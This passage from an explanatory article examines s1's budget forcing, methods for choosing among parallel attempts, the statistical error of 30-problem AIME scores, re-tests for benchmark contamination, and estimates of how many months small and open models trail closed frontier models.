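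The reason the chosen set did so well is less clear. It contained all the old AIME questions that passed the difficulty filter and Gemini solved, whereas a random 1,000 would contain only about 15 AIME questions. Familiarity with the style of the test could explain part of the gap, but the team did not train a version without those questions to check.

Yang (2026), one of s1's lead authors, argues in the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* that the base model could already reason and that fine-tuning only taught it to write the reasoning out. LIMO's results suggested much the same. Yang adds that about half the answers in the training set were wrong, and concludes that the model must have learned patterns of reasoning from them. The s1 team never compared this set with one of the same size containing only correct solutions, so the wrong ones may still have done some harm.

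The team's follow-up suggests that the model learns more than a format from the solutions it is trained on. A week after releasing s1, the team had DeepSeek-R1 write new solutions to the same 1,000 questions and trained the same base model on them. The resulting model, s1.1, solved 15 of the 30 questions on AIME 2025, compared with 8 for s1. As in the comparison by Tian and colleagues, only the model that wrote the solutions had changed.

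### Budget forcing

Each training solution had a marker where the thinking began and another where the answer began. The trained model writes the second marker itself when it has finished thinking, which gives an outside program a way to control the length:

- **To shorten the thinking,** the program inserts the answer marker when the model reaches a token limit, and can add "Final Answer:". The model then has to give the best answer it has.
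- **To lengthen the thinking,** the program blocks the answer marker when the model is about to write it, and adds "Wait" instead. The model continues as if it had written the word itself.

Muennighoff and colleagues call both of these budget forcing. In their example, someone asks s1-32B how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model goes through the word letter by letter but skips an r near the end and counts 2. When it is about to answer, the program adds "Wait", and the model goes back to the question, spells the word out again and counts 3.

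The team compared budget forcing with other ways of controlling length, using three measures. Here f(a) is the accuracy of a run that uses a thinking tokens on average:

- **Control** is the share of runs that stay within the length limits set for them.
- **Scaling** is the average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) over all pairs of runs in which b is longer than a. A positive value means that longer runs tend to score higher.
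- **Performance** is the highest accuracy in any run.

| Method, tested on AIME 2024 | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7 |
| Token limit stated in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0 |
| Step limit stated in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7 |
| Prompt to think briefly or at length | 50% | 25 | 36.7 |
| Resampling until an attempt is short enough | 100% | −35 | 40.0 |

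A token limit in the prompt failed because the model can't reliably count its own tokens. When the prompt limited the number of steps, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, so the total length hardly changed. Telling it to think briefly or at length gave the steepest slope, but that figure comes from only two runs. None of these methods reached the 50.0 that s1-32B scores without length control.

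The choice of word made little difference. After two forced continuations, the model scored 53.3 on AIME 2024 with "Wait" and 50.0 with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word, a difference of one question.

### What forced thinking added to the scores

| Model | Forced continuations | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 | 2 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
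| s1 | 4 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |
| s1.1 | 0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| s1.1 | 2 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 95.4 | 63.6 |

The headline gain on AIME 2024, from 50.0% to 56.7%, came from solving 17 of the 30 problems instead of 15, a difference that could have arisen by chance. On AIME 2025, the model solved 11 problems instead of 8. Accuracy levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and blocking the answer marker too often could make the model repeat itself instead of reasoning further.

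Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1-32B beats o1-preview by "up to 27%" on competition mathematics. The 27% is a relative improvement, from o1-preview's 44.6 to s1-32B's 56.7. The gap is 12 percentage points, or fewer than four questions. On GPQA Diamond, s1-32B trails o1-preview by almost 14 points.

Two details in the main results table are easy to misread. The s1-32B row combines the AIME score after four continuations with the MATH-500 and GPQA scores after two. The model listed as "QwQ-32B", with 50.0 on AIME 2024, is the November 2024 preview, not the finished model.

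### One long attempt or many separate ones

Budget forcing uses extra computation on a single line of reasoning, an approach researchers call sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes several independent attempts and a rule determines the final answer, as in the votes across 64 attempts in the previous section.

Muennighoff and colleagues expected sequential scaling to work better, since later steps can build on earlier ones. As evidence, they sampled up to 64 answers per question from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and took the most common one. This voting never matched s1-32B. But only s1-32B had been through reasoning training, so the comparison is weak evidence about which kind of scaling is better. DeepSeek's 32B student, which had reasoning training, gained more than ten points on AIME 2024 from voting over 64 answers.

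The team's last experiment supports running several attempts in parallel. When they prompted s1-32B to use up to 512 reasoning steps, it exceeded the length of text it can handle on 12 of the 30 questions, so accuracy dropped sharply. Separate attempts avoid this limit because each starts afresh. The team also ran 16 attempts per question with a second model scoring the partial solutions. With this method, accuracy improved more with extra computation than it did with plain voting or longer single attempts.

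Choosing among the attempts is the hard part. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 80 answers to each of 120 competition questions from 20 model configurations. The most accurate was Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, an open model with 30 billion parameters. It was right 75.6% of the time on a single attempt and 78.3% when its 80 answers were put to a vote. At least one of the 80 was right on 91.7% of the questions, so on 16 of the 120 the vote picked a wrong answer even though the model had found the right one.

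Some selection rules reduce accuracy as the number of attempts grows. When Hariri and colleagues picked the answer to whose tokens the model had assigned the highest average probability, accuracy fell from 75.6% with one attempt to 65.8% with 80. Each additional attempt is another chance for the rule to select a wrong answer with a high average probability.

Claim-level checking, which raised VibeThinker-3B's AIME 2026 score from 94.3 to 97.1, is a more elaborate rule. Each of the 32 attempts gets a weight based on how many of its five key claims hold up when the model checks them:

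r = (claims upheld / 5)⁵

An attempt whose claims all hold up gets a weight of 1. One failed claim reduces the weight to 0.33, and two reduce it to 0.08. The program adds the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the highest total, so one flawless attempt narrowly beats three that share a different answer and have one failed claim each.

On AIME 2026 the gain was less than one question on average. Xu and colleagues report larger gains on two tests with more room for improvement. The score rose from 89.3 to 95.4 on a 2025 contest run by Harvard and MIT students (HMMT), and from 76.4 to 80.6 on 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. On GPQA Diamond the gain was only 2.7 points, perhaps because checking can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Xu and colleagues don't report the score from a plain vote over the same 32 attempts, so it is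 unclear how much the claim checking adds to voting.

The method also reduces a small model's advantage in computation. Thirty-two attempts by a 3B model take roughly as much computation as one equally long attempt by a model with 96 billion parameters, not counting any checking. That is more than twice the 37 billion parameters that DeepSeek-R1 uses for each token, although VibeThinker-3B still needs far less memory.

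### Does "Wait" add ability or undo early stopping?

The s1.1 results cast doubt on the idea that forced thinking adds ability. Even without forced continuations, s1.1 was better than s1, and adding one or two didn't improve its score on either AIME paper. A likely explanation is that s1 had learned from Gemini's solutions to stop too early, and "Wait" made up for that. A model that already checks its work before answering has less to gain. This doesn't fully explain the results, since forced continuations did raise s1.1's score on GPQA Diamond by 3 points.

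Researchers who tried the method on other models also found little benefit. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) treats the two directions of budget forcing separately. Shortening the thinking produced a clear curve in every model, including those not trained in long reasoning. Problems need solutions of different lengths, so each tighter limit cuts off a few more of them. Appending "Wait" gave inconsistent results and much repetition, and none of the quick fixes the researchers tried solved this.

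Much of the rise in s1's chart of accuracy against thinking time may come from runs that the program cut short. Those runs can show that the model needs its usual thinking time, but not that extra time makes it more capable. Only the last few points, where the program forced the model to continue, are evidence on whether extra time helps, and they rest on two AIME questions.

*Budget Internalization* (2026) raises the same doubt about models trained by reinforcement learning with a fixed length limit. Inserting "Wait" up to four times made such a model write about 2,600 more tokens per AIME question, but its accuracy stopped rising at a total budget of about 16,000 tokens on AIME and GPQA Diamond, and about 32,000 on LiveCodeBench.

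The gains also depend on the language of the question. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, translated AIME 2024 into 55 languages and tested a 1.5B model built on DeepSeek's smallest distilled model. They raised the thinking budget from about 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, cutting the model off near the limit and adding "Wait" if it finished early. The score rose by about 20 points in English but by an average of only 1.94 in the other languages, and it fell in Latvian and Romanian. With limits this low, much of the English gain probably came from cutting off fewer solutions, but the other languages had the same limits, so this doesn't explain why they gained less. One possible explanation is that more time helps little when the model has misunderstood the question.

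Son and colleagues also conclude that, for the same amount of computation, long thinking has no clear advantage over drawing several answers and letting a judge model pick the best. But their comparison underestimates the judge's computation. The judge has 72 billion parameters, 48 times as many as the model that writes the answers, and their formula does not multiply the judge's computation by the number of tokens it reads. If it did, the judge would use far more computation than the model that writes the answers, and long thinking would compare much better.

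### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Versions or attempts with more thinking sometimes did worse. Muennighoff and colleagues trained one version of s1 with a limit of 4,096 tokens per example, which cut off 74% of the solutions, so few of its training examples showed how to finish. On AIME 2024, it used an average of 20,721 thinking tokens and scored 30.0, while the version trained on complete solutions used 6,984 and scored 50.0.

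The resampling method showed a similar pattern among attempts by a single model. The team had s1-32B repeat each AIME question until it produced a solution below a given length. With a limit of 3,500 tokens this took 655 tries on average, yet accuracy was higher under strict limits than under loose ones. In one question they examined, the short solution went straight to the right approach, while the longer one kept backtracking. Short attempts tend to be those that start well, and long ones often contain a mistake the model then tries to fix.

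A model that is backtracking in a long attempt may still recover, and accuracy falls when a program forces it to answer early. Short length is therefore more useful as a clue for choosing among finished attempts than as a target.

More thinking can still improve accuracy overall when training has prepared the model for it. Hariri and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort on 186 competition problems, with 80 attempts at each problem and a second model to choose among them. Accuracy was 58.1% at low effort, 75.8% at medium and 81.7% at high. But 16% of the attempts at high effort reached the limit of 81,920 tokens, about 200 book pages, and none did at low effort.

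## Re-tests: how much of the match survives fresh problems and repeated runs

The headline gain in the s1 experiment came from two AIME questions, and many claims that a small model matches o1 depend on differences of about that size. Such a match could be luck on a short test. The model could also have seen the problems in training, or its developers could have compared it with an unusually low o1 score. Researchers have checked for all three by repeating runs, using new problems and testing rival models under the same conditions.

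### How far a score on 30 problems can be off

Let p be the chance that a model solves a problem of the kind AIME sets. Count a solved problem as 1 and a failed one as 0. The result differs from p by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared difference, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For 30 independent problems the variances add up to 30p(1 − p). The score is the total divided by 30, which divides the variance by 30². The standard error, or the typical distance between the score and p, is the square root of what remains:

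SE = √(p(1 − p)/30)

s1-32B's score of 56.7% has a standard error of √(0.567 × 0.433/30) ≈ 0.090, or 9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 39% to 74%. That range includes both o1-preview's 44.6% and o1-mini's 70.0%.

The gain from 50.0 to 56.7 needs a different calculation, because s1-32B was tested on the same 30 problems both times. Suppose its 15 correct answers stayed correct and two wrong ones became correct. If each change were equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, both would be improvements one time in four. Muennighoff and colleagues had the model always pick its most probable token, so each score comes from one answer per problem.

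DeepSeek and Weibo average over 64 runs, which removes only part of the error. A model that always solves 14 of the 30 problems, never solves 10, and solves the other 6 half the time would also average 56.7%. Luck on those 6 problems moves a single run's score by about 4 points, and averaging over 64 runs cuts that to half a point. But another year's test might contain 12 or 17 problems that the model always solves. This variation in the problems adds an error of about 8 points however often the model repeats the test, so 64 runs reduce the total standard error only from 9.0 to 8.1 points.

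Two models tested on the same exam share some of this error, since an easy set of problems raises both scores. Averaged scores are therefore better for ranking models on one exam than for predicting their scores on the next.

### Repeating the runs under one set of conditions

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much scores vary. They tested nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, running each one 20 times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. They report that scores varied by 5 to 15 points between seeds. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

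They then re-tested a larger group of models with the same software and hardware, choosing the best sampling settings for each. Each AIME score is an average of ten runs, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs:

| Model | AIME 2024, developers' figure | AIME 2024, re-test | AIME 2025, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 28.9 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
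| DeepSeek's 7B student | 55.5 | 52.3 ± 6.3 | 39.0 ± 5.9 |

The re-tests largely reproduced DeepSeek's figures. DeepScaleR lost six points, but on both papers it still scored about eight points higher than the 1.5B student it started from. Most other models trained from that student with reinforcement learning showed no clear gain. The three Open-RS models, for example, scored between 28.9 and 31.3 on AIME 2024, although their developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests.

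Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning tends to overfit to AIME 2024, while fine-tuning on worked solutions generalises better. Their best evidence comes from models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. One of them, LIMR, scored 30.7 on AIME 2024, ten points above its base model, but 7.8 on AIME 2025, about a point below the base model. However, a drop from one year to the next is not unique to reinforcement learning, since DeepSeek's 7B student was trained without it and still fell by 13 points.

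Before anyone had trained it to reason at length, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7 on the 2024 problems and 8.7 on the 2025 problems. One possible reason for the gap is that its training data included the 2024 problems.

### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorization by giving models only the start of a question. If a model completes the question word for word, that is strong evidence that it memorized it. In one case, they gave Qwen2.5-7B the opening words of a MATH-500 question about how many positive integers have a certain property. The model reproduced the rest, which concerned powers of 2, word for word and then answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed it as a different question.

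The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, differ sharply between old and new tests:

| Test | Exact continuation from the first 60% | Correct answers, full question | Correct answers, first 40% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 68.5 | 31.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 14.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 |

On AIME 2024 the model did almost as well when it saw less than half of each question, which suggests that it remembered most of the answers it got right. The effect disappears on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions and none from either AIME year.

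These findings matter because many small reasoning models, including DeepSeek's 7B student and VibeThinker-1.5B, start from Qwen2.5-Math models. Wu and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-32B, the basis of s1-32B and DeepSeek's 32B student. In the newer Qwen3 family, however, the share of AIME 2024 questions that models continued word for word rose with model size, from 16.7% for the 4B base model to 33.3% for the 14B one.

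Memory that yields 14% can't directly explain the 55.5 that DeepSeek's 7B student scored. But later training might bring out answers that the base model had stored and rarely produced. Wu and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which are unrelated to whether an answer is right. Its MATH-500 score still rose noticeably, while the same training did little or nothing for a Llama model.

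Researchers repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only training with correct rewards produced steady improvement. The Qwen model eventually did better in a single attempt than it had in the best of 16 attempts before training. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a small model's ability to solve new problems, but a higher score on MATH-500 or AIME 2024 is poor evidence that it has.

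### Which models kept their scores on a new paper

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, avoid the problem by testing models on competitions within hours or days of their taking place. Each model gets four attempts at every problem. For AIME 2025, their scores compare with earlier AIME 2024 figures as follows:

| Model | AIME 2024, as reported | AIME 2025, MathArena | Change |
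|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 56.7 | 50.0 | −6.7 |
| LIMO | 57.1 | 49.2 | −7.9 |
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 28.9 | 20.0 | −8.9 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 72.6 | 60.0 | −12.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 | 33.3 | −16.7 |
| DeepSeek's 14B student | 69.7 | 49.2 | −20.5 |

The two models trained on about a thousand examples held up best, and s1.1-32B scored exactly what its developers reported for AIME 2025. The 14B distilled model, which had seemed to match o1-mini on AIME 2024, lost more than a quarter of its score.

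A drop could also mean that AIME 2025 was harder than AIME 2024. Balunovic and colleagues allow for this by comparing models with human participants. If the humans at a given rank score lower one year, a model at the same level should score lower too. After this adjustment, many models still did 10 to 20 points better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would predict. QwQ-32B-Preview stood out most, at about 40 points above the prediction, which the team calls extreme contamination. Its raw drop was 17 points, so the exact figure depends heavily on the adjustment.

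The 2025 exam was not completely new either. The team searched the web and found similar versions of 8 of its 30 problems. Most were among the easier ones, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results. In HMMT, a less well-known contest run by Harvard and MIT, the team found only one such problem, and models' scores differed much less between 2024 and 2025.

### VibeThinker-3B on LeetCode

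In programming, the most recent test of this kind for a small model is VibeThinker-3B's run on eight LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. The model tried each contest's four problems four times and passed on 123 of 128 first submissions. Because there were only 32 different problems, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. GPT-5.2 passed 122 times, Gemini 3 Flash 124 times and GPT-5.3-Codex all 128 times. VibeThinker-3B's score is too close to those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to tell which of the three is better.

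Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result, because the base model is much older than the contests and Xu and colleagues published their report only 15 days after the last one. They don't say when they stopped collecting training data, so the dates alone can't rule out that it included a few of the earliest problems.

Fresh problems can still resemble old ones. LeetCode contests draw on standard techniques, and a model trained on thousands of similar problems may only need to recognise which technique fits. That takes skill, but the test doesn't measure how well the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of programming task.

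The ranking is also hard to reconcile with other coding tests. GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, passed only 98 times, although it beats VibeThinker-3B on LiveCodeBench v6 by 85.5 to 80.2. The LeetCode result is good evidence that VibeThinker-3B reliably solves new contest problems, but weak evidence that it is a better programmer than the models ranked below it.

### Which o1 score a model has to beat

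Even with reliable scores for the small models, the result depends on the figure chosen for the rival. DeepSeek's AIME 2024 figure for o1-mini, 63.6, is about two questions below OpenAI's 70.0, and the choice between them decides whether several models "beat o1-mini":

| Model | AIME 2024 | Lead over o1-mini at 63.6 | Lead over o1-mini at 70.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B model trained on OpenThoughts | 68.0 | +4.4 | −2.0 |
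| DeepSeek's 14B student | 69.7 | +6.1 | −0.3 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 70.2 | +6.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 72.6 | +9.0 | +2.6 |

With DeepSeek's figure, all four models win by more than one question. With OpenAI's, none does.

DeepScaleR's claim depends even more on which scores are compared. Luo, Tan and colleagues, who developed the model, announced that its score of 43.1 surpassed o1-preview's, which they listed as 40.0. But 43.1 is below the 44.6 that OpenAI reported for o1-preview in September, and only a third of a question above the 42.0 it reported in December. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured DeepScaleR at 37.0, which is below all three o1-preview scores.

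The choice of comparison score also matters for the full o1. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model is 1.8 points behind OpenAI's September score but 6.6 points behind the December one.

A low starting score can also exaggerate progress. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 on MATH-500 with the official chat format and 72.2 without it. A base model hasn't been trained on that format, so training that only teaches it the format can look like a gain of about 20 points in mathematics.

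### The 2025 models against o1 under the same conditions

MathArena avoids the choice of comparator because its team ran o1 as well, on the same problems and with the same number of attempts. The scores below have 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| o1, medium effort | 81.7 ± 6.9 | 48.3 ± 8.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.8 ± 8.5 | 47.5 ± 8.9 |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 60.0 ± 8.8 | 33.3 ± 8.4 |
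| s1.1-32B | 50.0 ± 8.9 | 37.5 ± 8.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 89.2 ± 5.6 | 75.0 ± 7.7 |

These intervals treat four answers to one problem as answers to four different problems. They are therefore too narrow, by up to a factor of two, as a guide to performance on new sets of problems. To compare models on the same set, the team uses a separate test that pairs the results problem by problem.

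DeepSeek's 32B student scored within two points of o1 on AIME 2024 but trailed it by 22 points on AIME 2025 and 15 on HMMT. The paired test places it clearly below o1 on both. The near-match was largely specific to AIME 2024. Contamination may be part of the reason, but training on many problems in the style of older AIME exams could have a similar effect.

QwQ-32B did better, trailing o1 by 16 points on AIME 2025 but scoring level with it on HMMT, where the problems are harder. Alibaba released it in March 2025, after both contests, so its training data could have included the problems. DeepSeek's student models are better protected against this because they came out in January.

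s1.1-32B trailed o1 most in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Across the two contests, it solved 19.7% of these problems, while o1 solved 61.8%. The two were much closer in geometry, at 51.3% and 59.2%. According to MathArena, the weaker models do well in geometry because they can often solve the simpler problems by brute force, using coordinates.

Later small models overtook o1. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b beat it on both contests, by 27 points on HMMT. gpt-oss-20b came out after those contests, but Xu and colleagues list it at 90.2 on AIME 2026, which took place after its release. They list Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an Alibaba model from July 2025 with only 4 billion parameters, at 79.0 on the same exam, about the same as o1's best published AIME 2024 score. Small open models therefore did reach o1's level in competition mathematics, but the evidence is much stronger for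 the models of mid-2025 than for those of January.

AIME is no longer very useful for comparing leading models. Xu and colleagues list eleven models with scores between 90.1 and 95.8 on AIME 2026, a range of less than two questions. VibeThinker-3B is among them with 94.3, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 91.7, but the standard error at this level is about 4 points.

IMO-AnswerBench, a longer and harder test with 400 olympiad-level problems, separates the same models. VibeThinker-3B scores 76.4, compared with 61.9 for gpt-oss-20b and 83.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. The standard error is about 2 points.

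## Release dates and scores: how many months behind small and open models run

Small open models reached o1's level in competition mathematics in mid-2025, about eight months after OpenAI released o1 to the public. For broader sets of tests, estimates of the delay range from under two months to more than eleven.

Part of that spread arises because some estimates cover small models, which fit on one graphics card, while others cover the best open models of any size. The leading open models now have a trillion parameters or more, far too many for a home computer.

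### One model, four lags

An open model's lag is the time between the day a closed model first reached its score and the day the open model came out:

lag = open model's release date − first date a closed model reached its score

In August 2025, Epoch AI published a table of scores and release dates for small open models and closed frontier models. It dates QwQ-32B to 6 March 2025, which gives these lags:

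| Test | QwQ-32B's score | First closed model to reach it | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 48 | o1 (52) | 5 December 2024 | 91 days |
| MMLU-Pro | 76 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version (77) | 22 October 2024 | 135 days |
| GPQA Diamond | 59 | o1-mini (60) | 12 September 2024 | 175 days |
| LM Arena | 1,336 | GPT-4o (1,343) | 13 May 2024 | 297 days |

The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines several benchmarks into one score. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. LM Arena shows users two answers to their question and uses their votes for the better one to calculate chess-style ratings.

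The lags differ partly because the tests reward different abilities. QwQ-32B was strongest in mathematics and coding, which counted towards the Intelligence Index. LM Arena users rated GPT-4o slightly above o1-mini, so skill at solving hard problems evidently earned a model few extra votes there.

The other reason is that the closed frontier moves in jumps. No closed model scored between o1-mini's 43 and o1's 52 on the Intelligence Index, so the lag for any open model in that range is counted from o1's release. Small differences in score can therefore change the lag by months. If QwQ-32B had scored 75 on MMLU-Pro instead of 76, it would have matched the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024, and its lag would have been 259 days instead of 135. If it had scored 63 on GPQA Diamond instead of 59, its lag on that test would have been 91 days instead of 175. Four points is about one standard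 error on a test with 198 questions, so luck alone could account for that 84-day difference.

### Small models: 6 to 12 months in 2025

To smooth out the jumps, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the best small models' scores over time and another to the frontier models' scores, then measured the average horizontal distance between the lines in months. The average lag was 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena. The first three figures are not independent, because the Intelligence Index includes MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

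Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than the lag in scores. The re-tests on AIME 2025 support this, since DeepSeek's distilled 32B model nearly matched o1 on the old exam but scored far below it on the new one.

The same table gives lags for individual models, calculated in the same way as QwQ-32B's:

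| Small model | Release | Lag on the Intelligence Index | Lag on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 days | 77 days |
| DeepSeek's 32B student | 22 January 2025 | 132 days | 132 days |
| QwQ-32B | 6 March 2025 | 91 days | 175 days |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 15 July 2025 | 222 days | 222 days |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | 29 July 2025 | 180 days | 236 days |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 August 2025 | 243 days | 327 days |

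The earliest small reasoning models came soon after the first closed ones, but later small models trailed by six months or more. The GPQA lags may be longer than the table shows, because it leaves out o1-preview. If OpenAI's own score of 73.3 for that model is comparable, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 was 320 days behind on GPQA Diamond.

The first small model in the table to match o1 itself on the Intelligence Index was Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, which scored 53 against o1's 52 and came out 236 days later. None had reached o1's score of 75 on GPQA Diamond by August 2025, although EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the South Korean company LG, came within a point.

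Epoch AI's size limit depends on how much text the model has to hold in memory. The limit is 40 billion parameters on a 32 GB card, assuming four-bit compression and 8,000 tokens of text. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. On the same assumptions, that much text would take 15 GB and lower the limit to about 25 billion parameters, which would exclude every 32B model in the table. The assumed memory per token is probably too high for the Qwen models, since QwQ-32B-Preview needs only 8 or 9 GB for 32,768 tokens.

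### Small models since then

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, shows no later estimate for consumer hardware, but benchmark data it published in May 2026 allows a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, Alibaba's hosted version of an open model with 35 billion parameters, is dated 25 February 2026 and scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, scores 147.3, so the small model was at least 315 days behind, or more than ten months. The small model's score has a wide margin of error, from 141 to 151, and the upper end is above the 150 scored by GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

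By this measure, small models were close behind large open ones. Kimi K2.5, a far larger open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a month earlier, scores 148.2, about three points more.

Small open models compare much less favourably on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) reports a score of 11 for MiniCPM5-15B, a Chinese reasoning model from December 2026. It has 15 billion parameters, which occupy about 8 GB at four bits each, and uses fewer than 3 billion of them for each token. K2 Horizon, with 36 billion parameters, scores 14, and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B scores 6.

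Frontier models score several times as much. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, with 55. By 4 December the best closed models were 11 or 12 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). If Kimi's score had not changed, the best closed models scored about 66.

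Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index from time to time, so the October and December scores may not be exactly comparable, though a change of version is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The 2025 index used easier tests, so the drop from QwQ-32B's 48 to MiniCPM5-15B's 11 does not mean that small models have become worse. Converting the 11 into months would require scores for older closed models on the same version.

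MiniCPM5-15B leads only among models that use fewer than 4 billion parameters per token, so another model that fits on one card, such as Qwen3.8 27B, may do better. Even so, these small models trail the best open model on this index by much more than the best open model trails the closed frontier.

### Open models of any size: two to six months on public indices

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At four bits each, they take up 1,400 GB, which would fill the memory of 44 top consumer graphics cards. A company or university can rent or buy that much hardware, but very few individuals could run the model themselves.

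Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 3.5 months since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until o1-mini came out.

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months. That is well within the margin of error of the earlier estimate, and the method had changed, so it is not evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

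The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated lags for individual models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over long periods:

| Open model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
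| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

DeepSeek-R1's 130-day lag runs from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. If R1 had reached the full o1's score on this index, its lag would have been 46 days.

A model's lag is smallest at release and grows every day after that. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. On 3 December it was still the best open model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's four-month average includes this growth because it covers every day of the period, including days when the best open model was already months old. Raschka's figures cover only the lag at release, which is one reason they tend to be shorter.

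### Why the estimates disagree

Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's model from July 2026, has at least three published lag estimates. Raschka puts it 95 days behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI.

The two indices weight their tests differently. According to scaling01, tests of AI agents and short coding tasks make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and someone at Artificial Analysis chose those weights. The ECI instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the scores of all the models that took it. It assumes that a model with capability C will get a share of a benchmark right equal to

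σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. Doing well on an easy benchmark adds little to a strong model's estimate, because the formula gives all strong models high scores on it. Epoch AI had run only a few of its tests on Kimi K3 when scaling01 made the calculation, so the ECI lag is provisional. One of those early tests was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which Kimi K3 did poorly, scoring below a closed model that was seven months old.

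#### When a near miss counts as a match

Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up when the closed model is not significantly better. In the 2026 estimate, it recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and the open model passes if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. This rule is generous, since a model that is probably somewhat worse can still pass. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

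The October 2025 estimate of three months used a similar rule, under which DeepSeek-V2, with an ECI score of 125, counted as matching GPT-4, with 126.

#### Public and private tests

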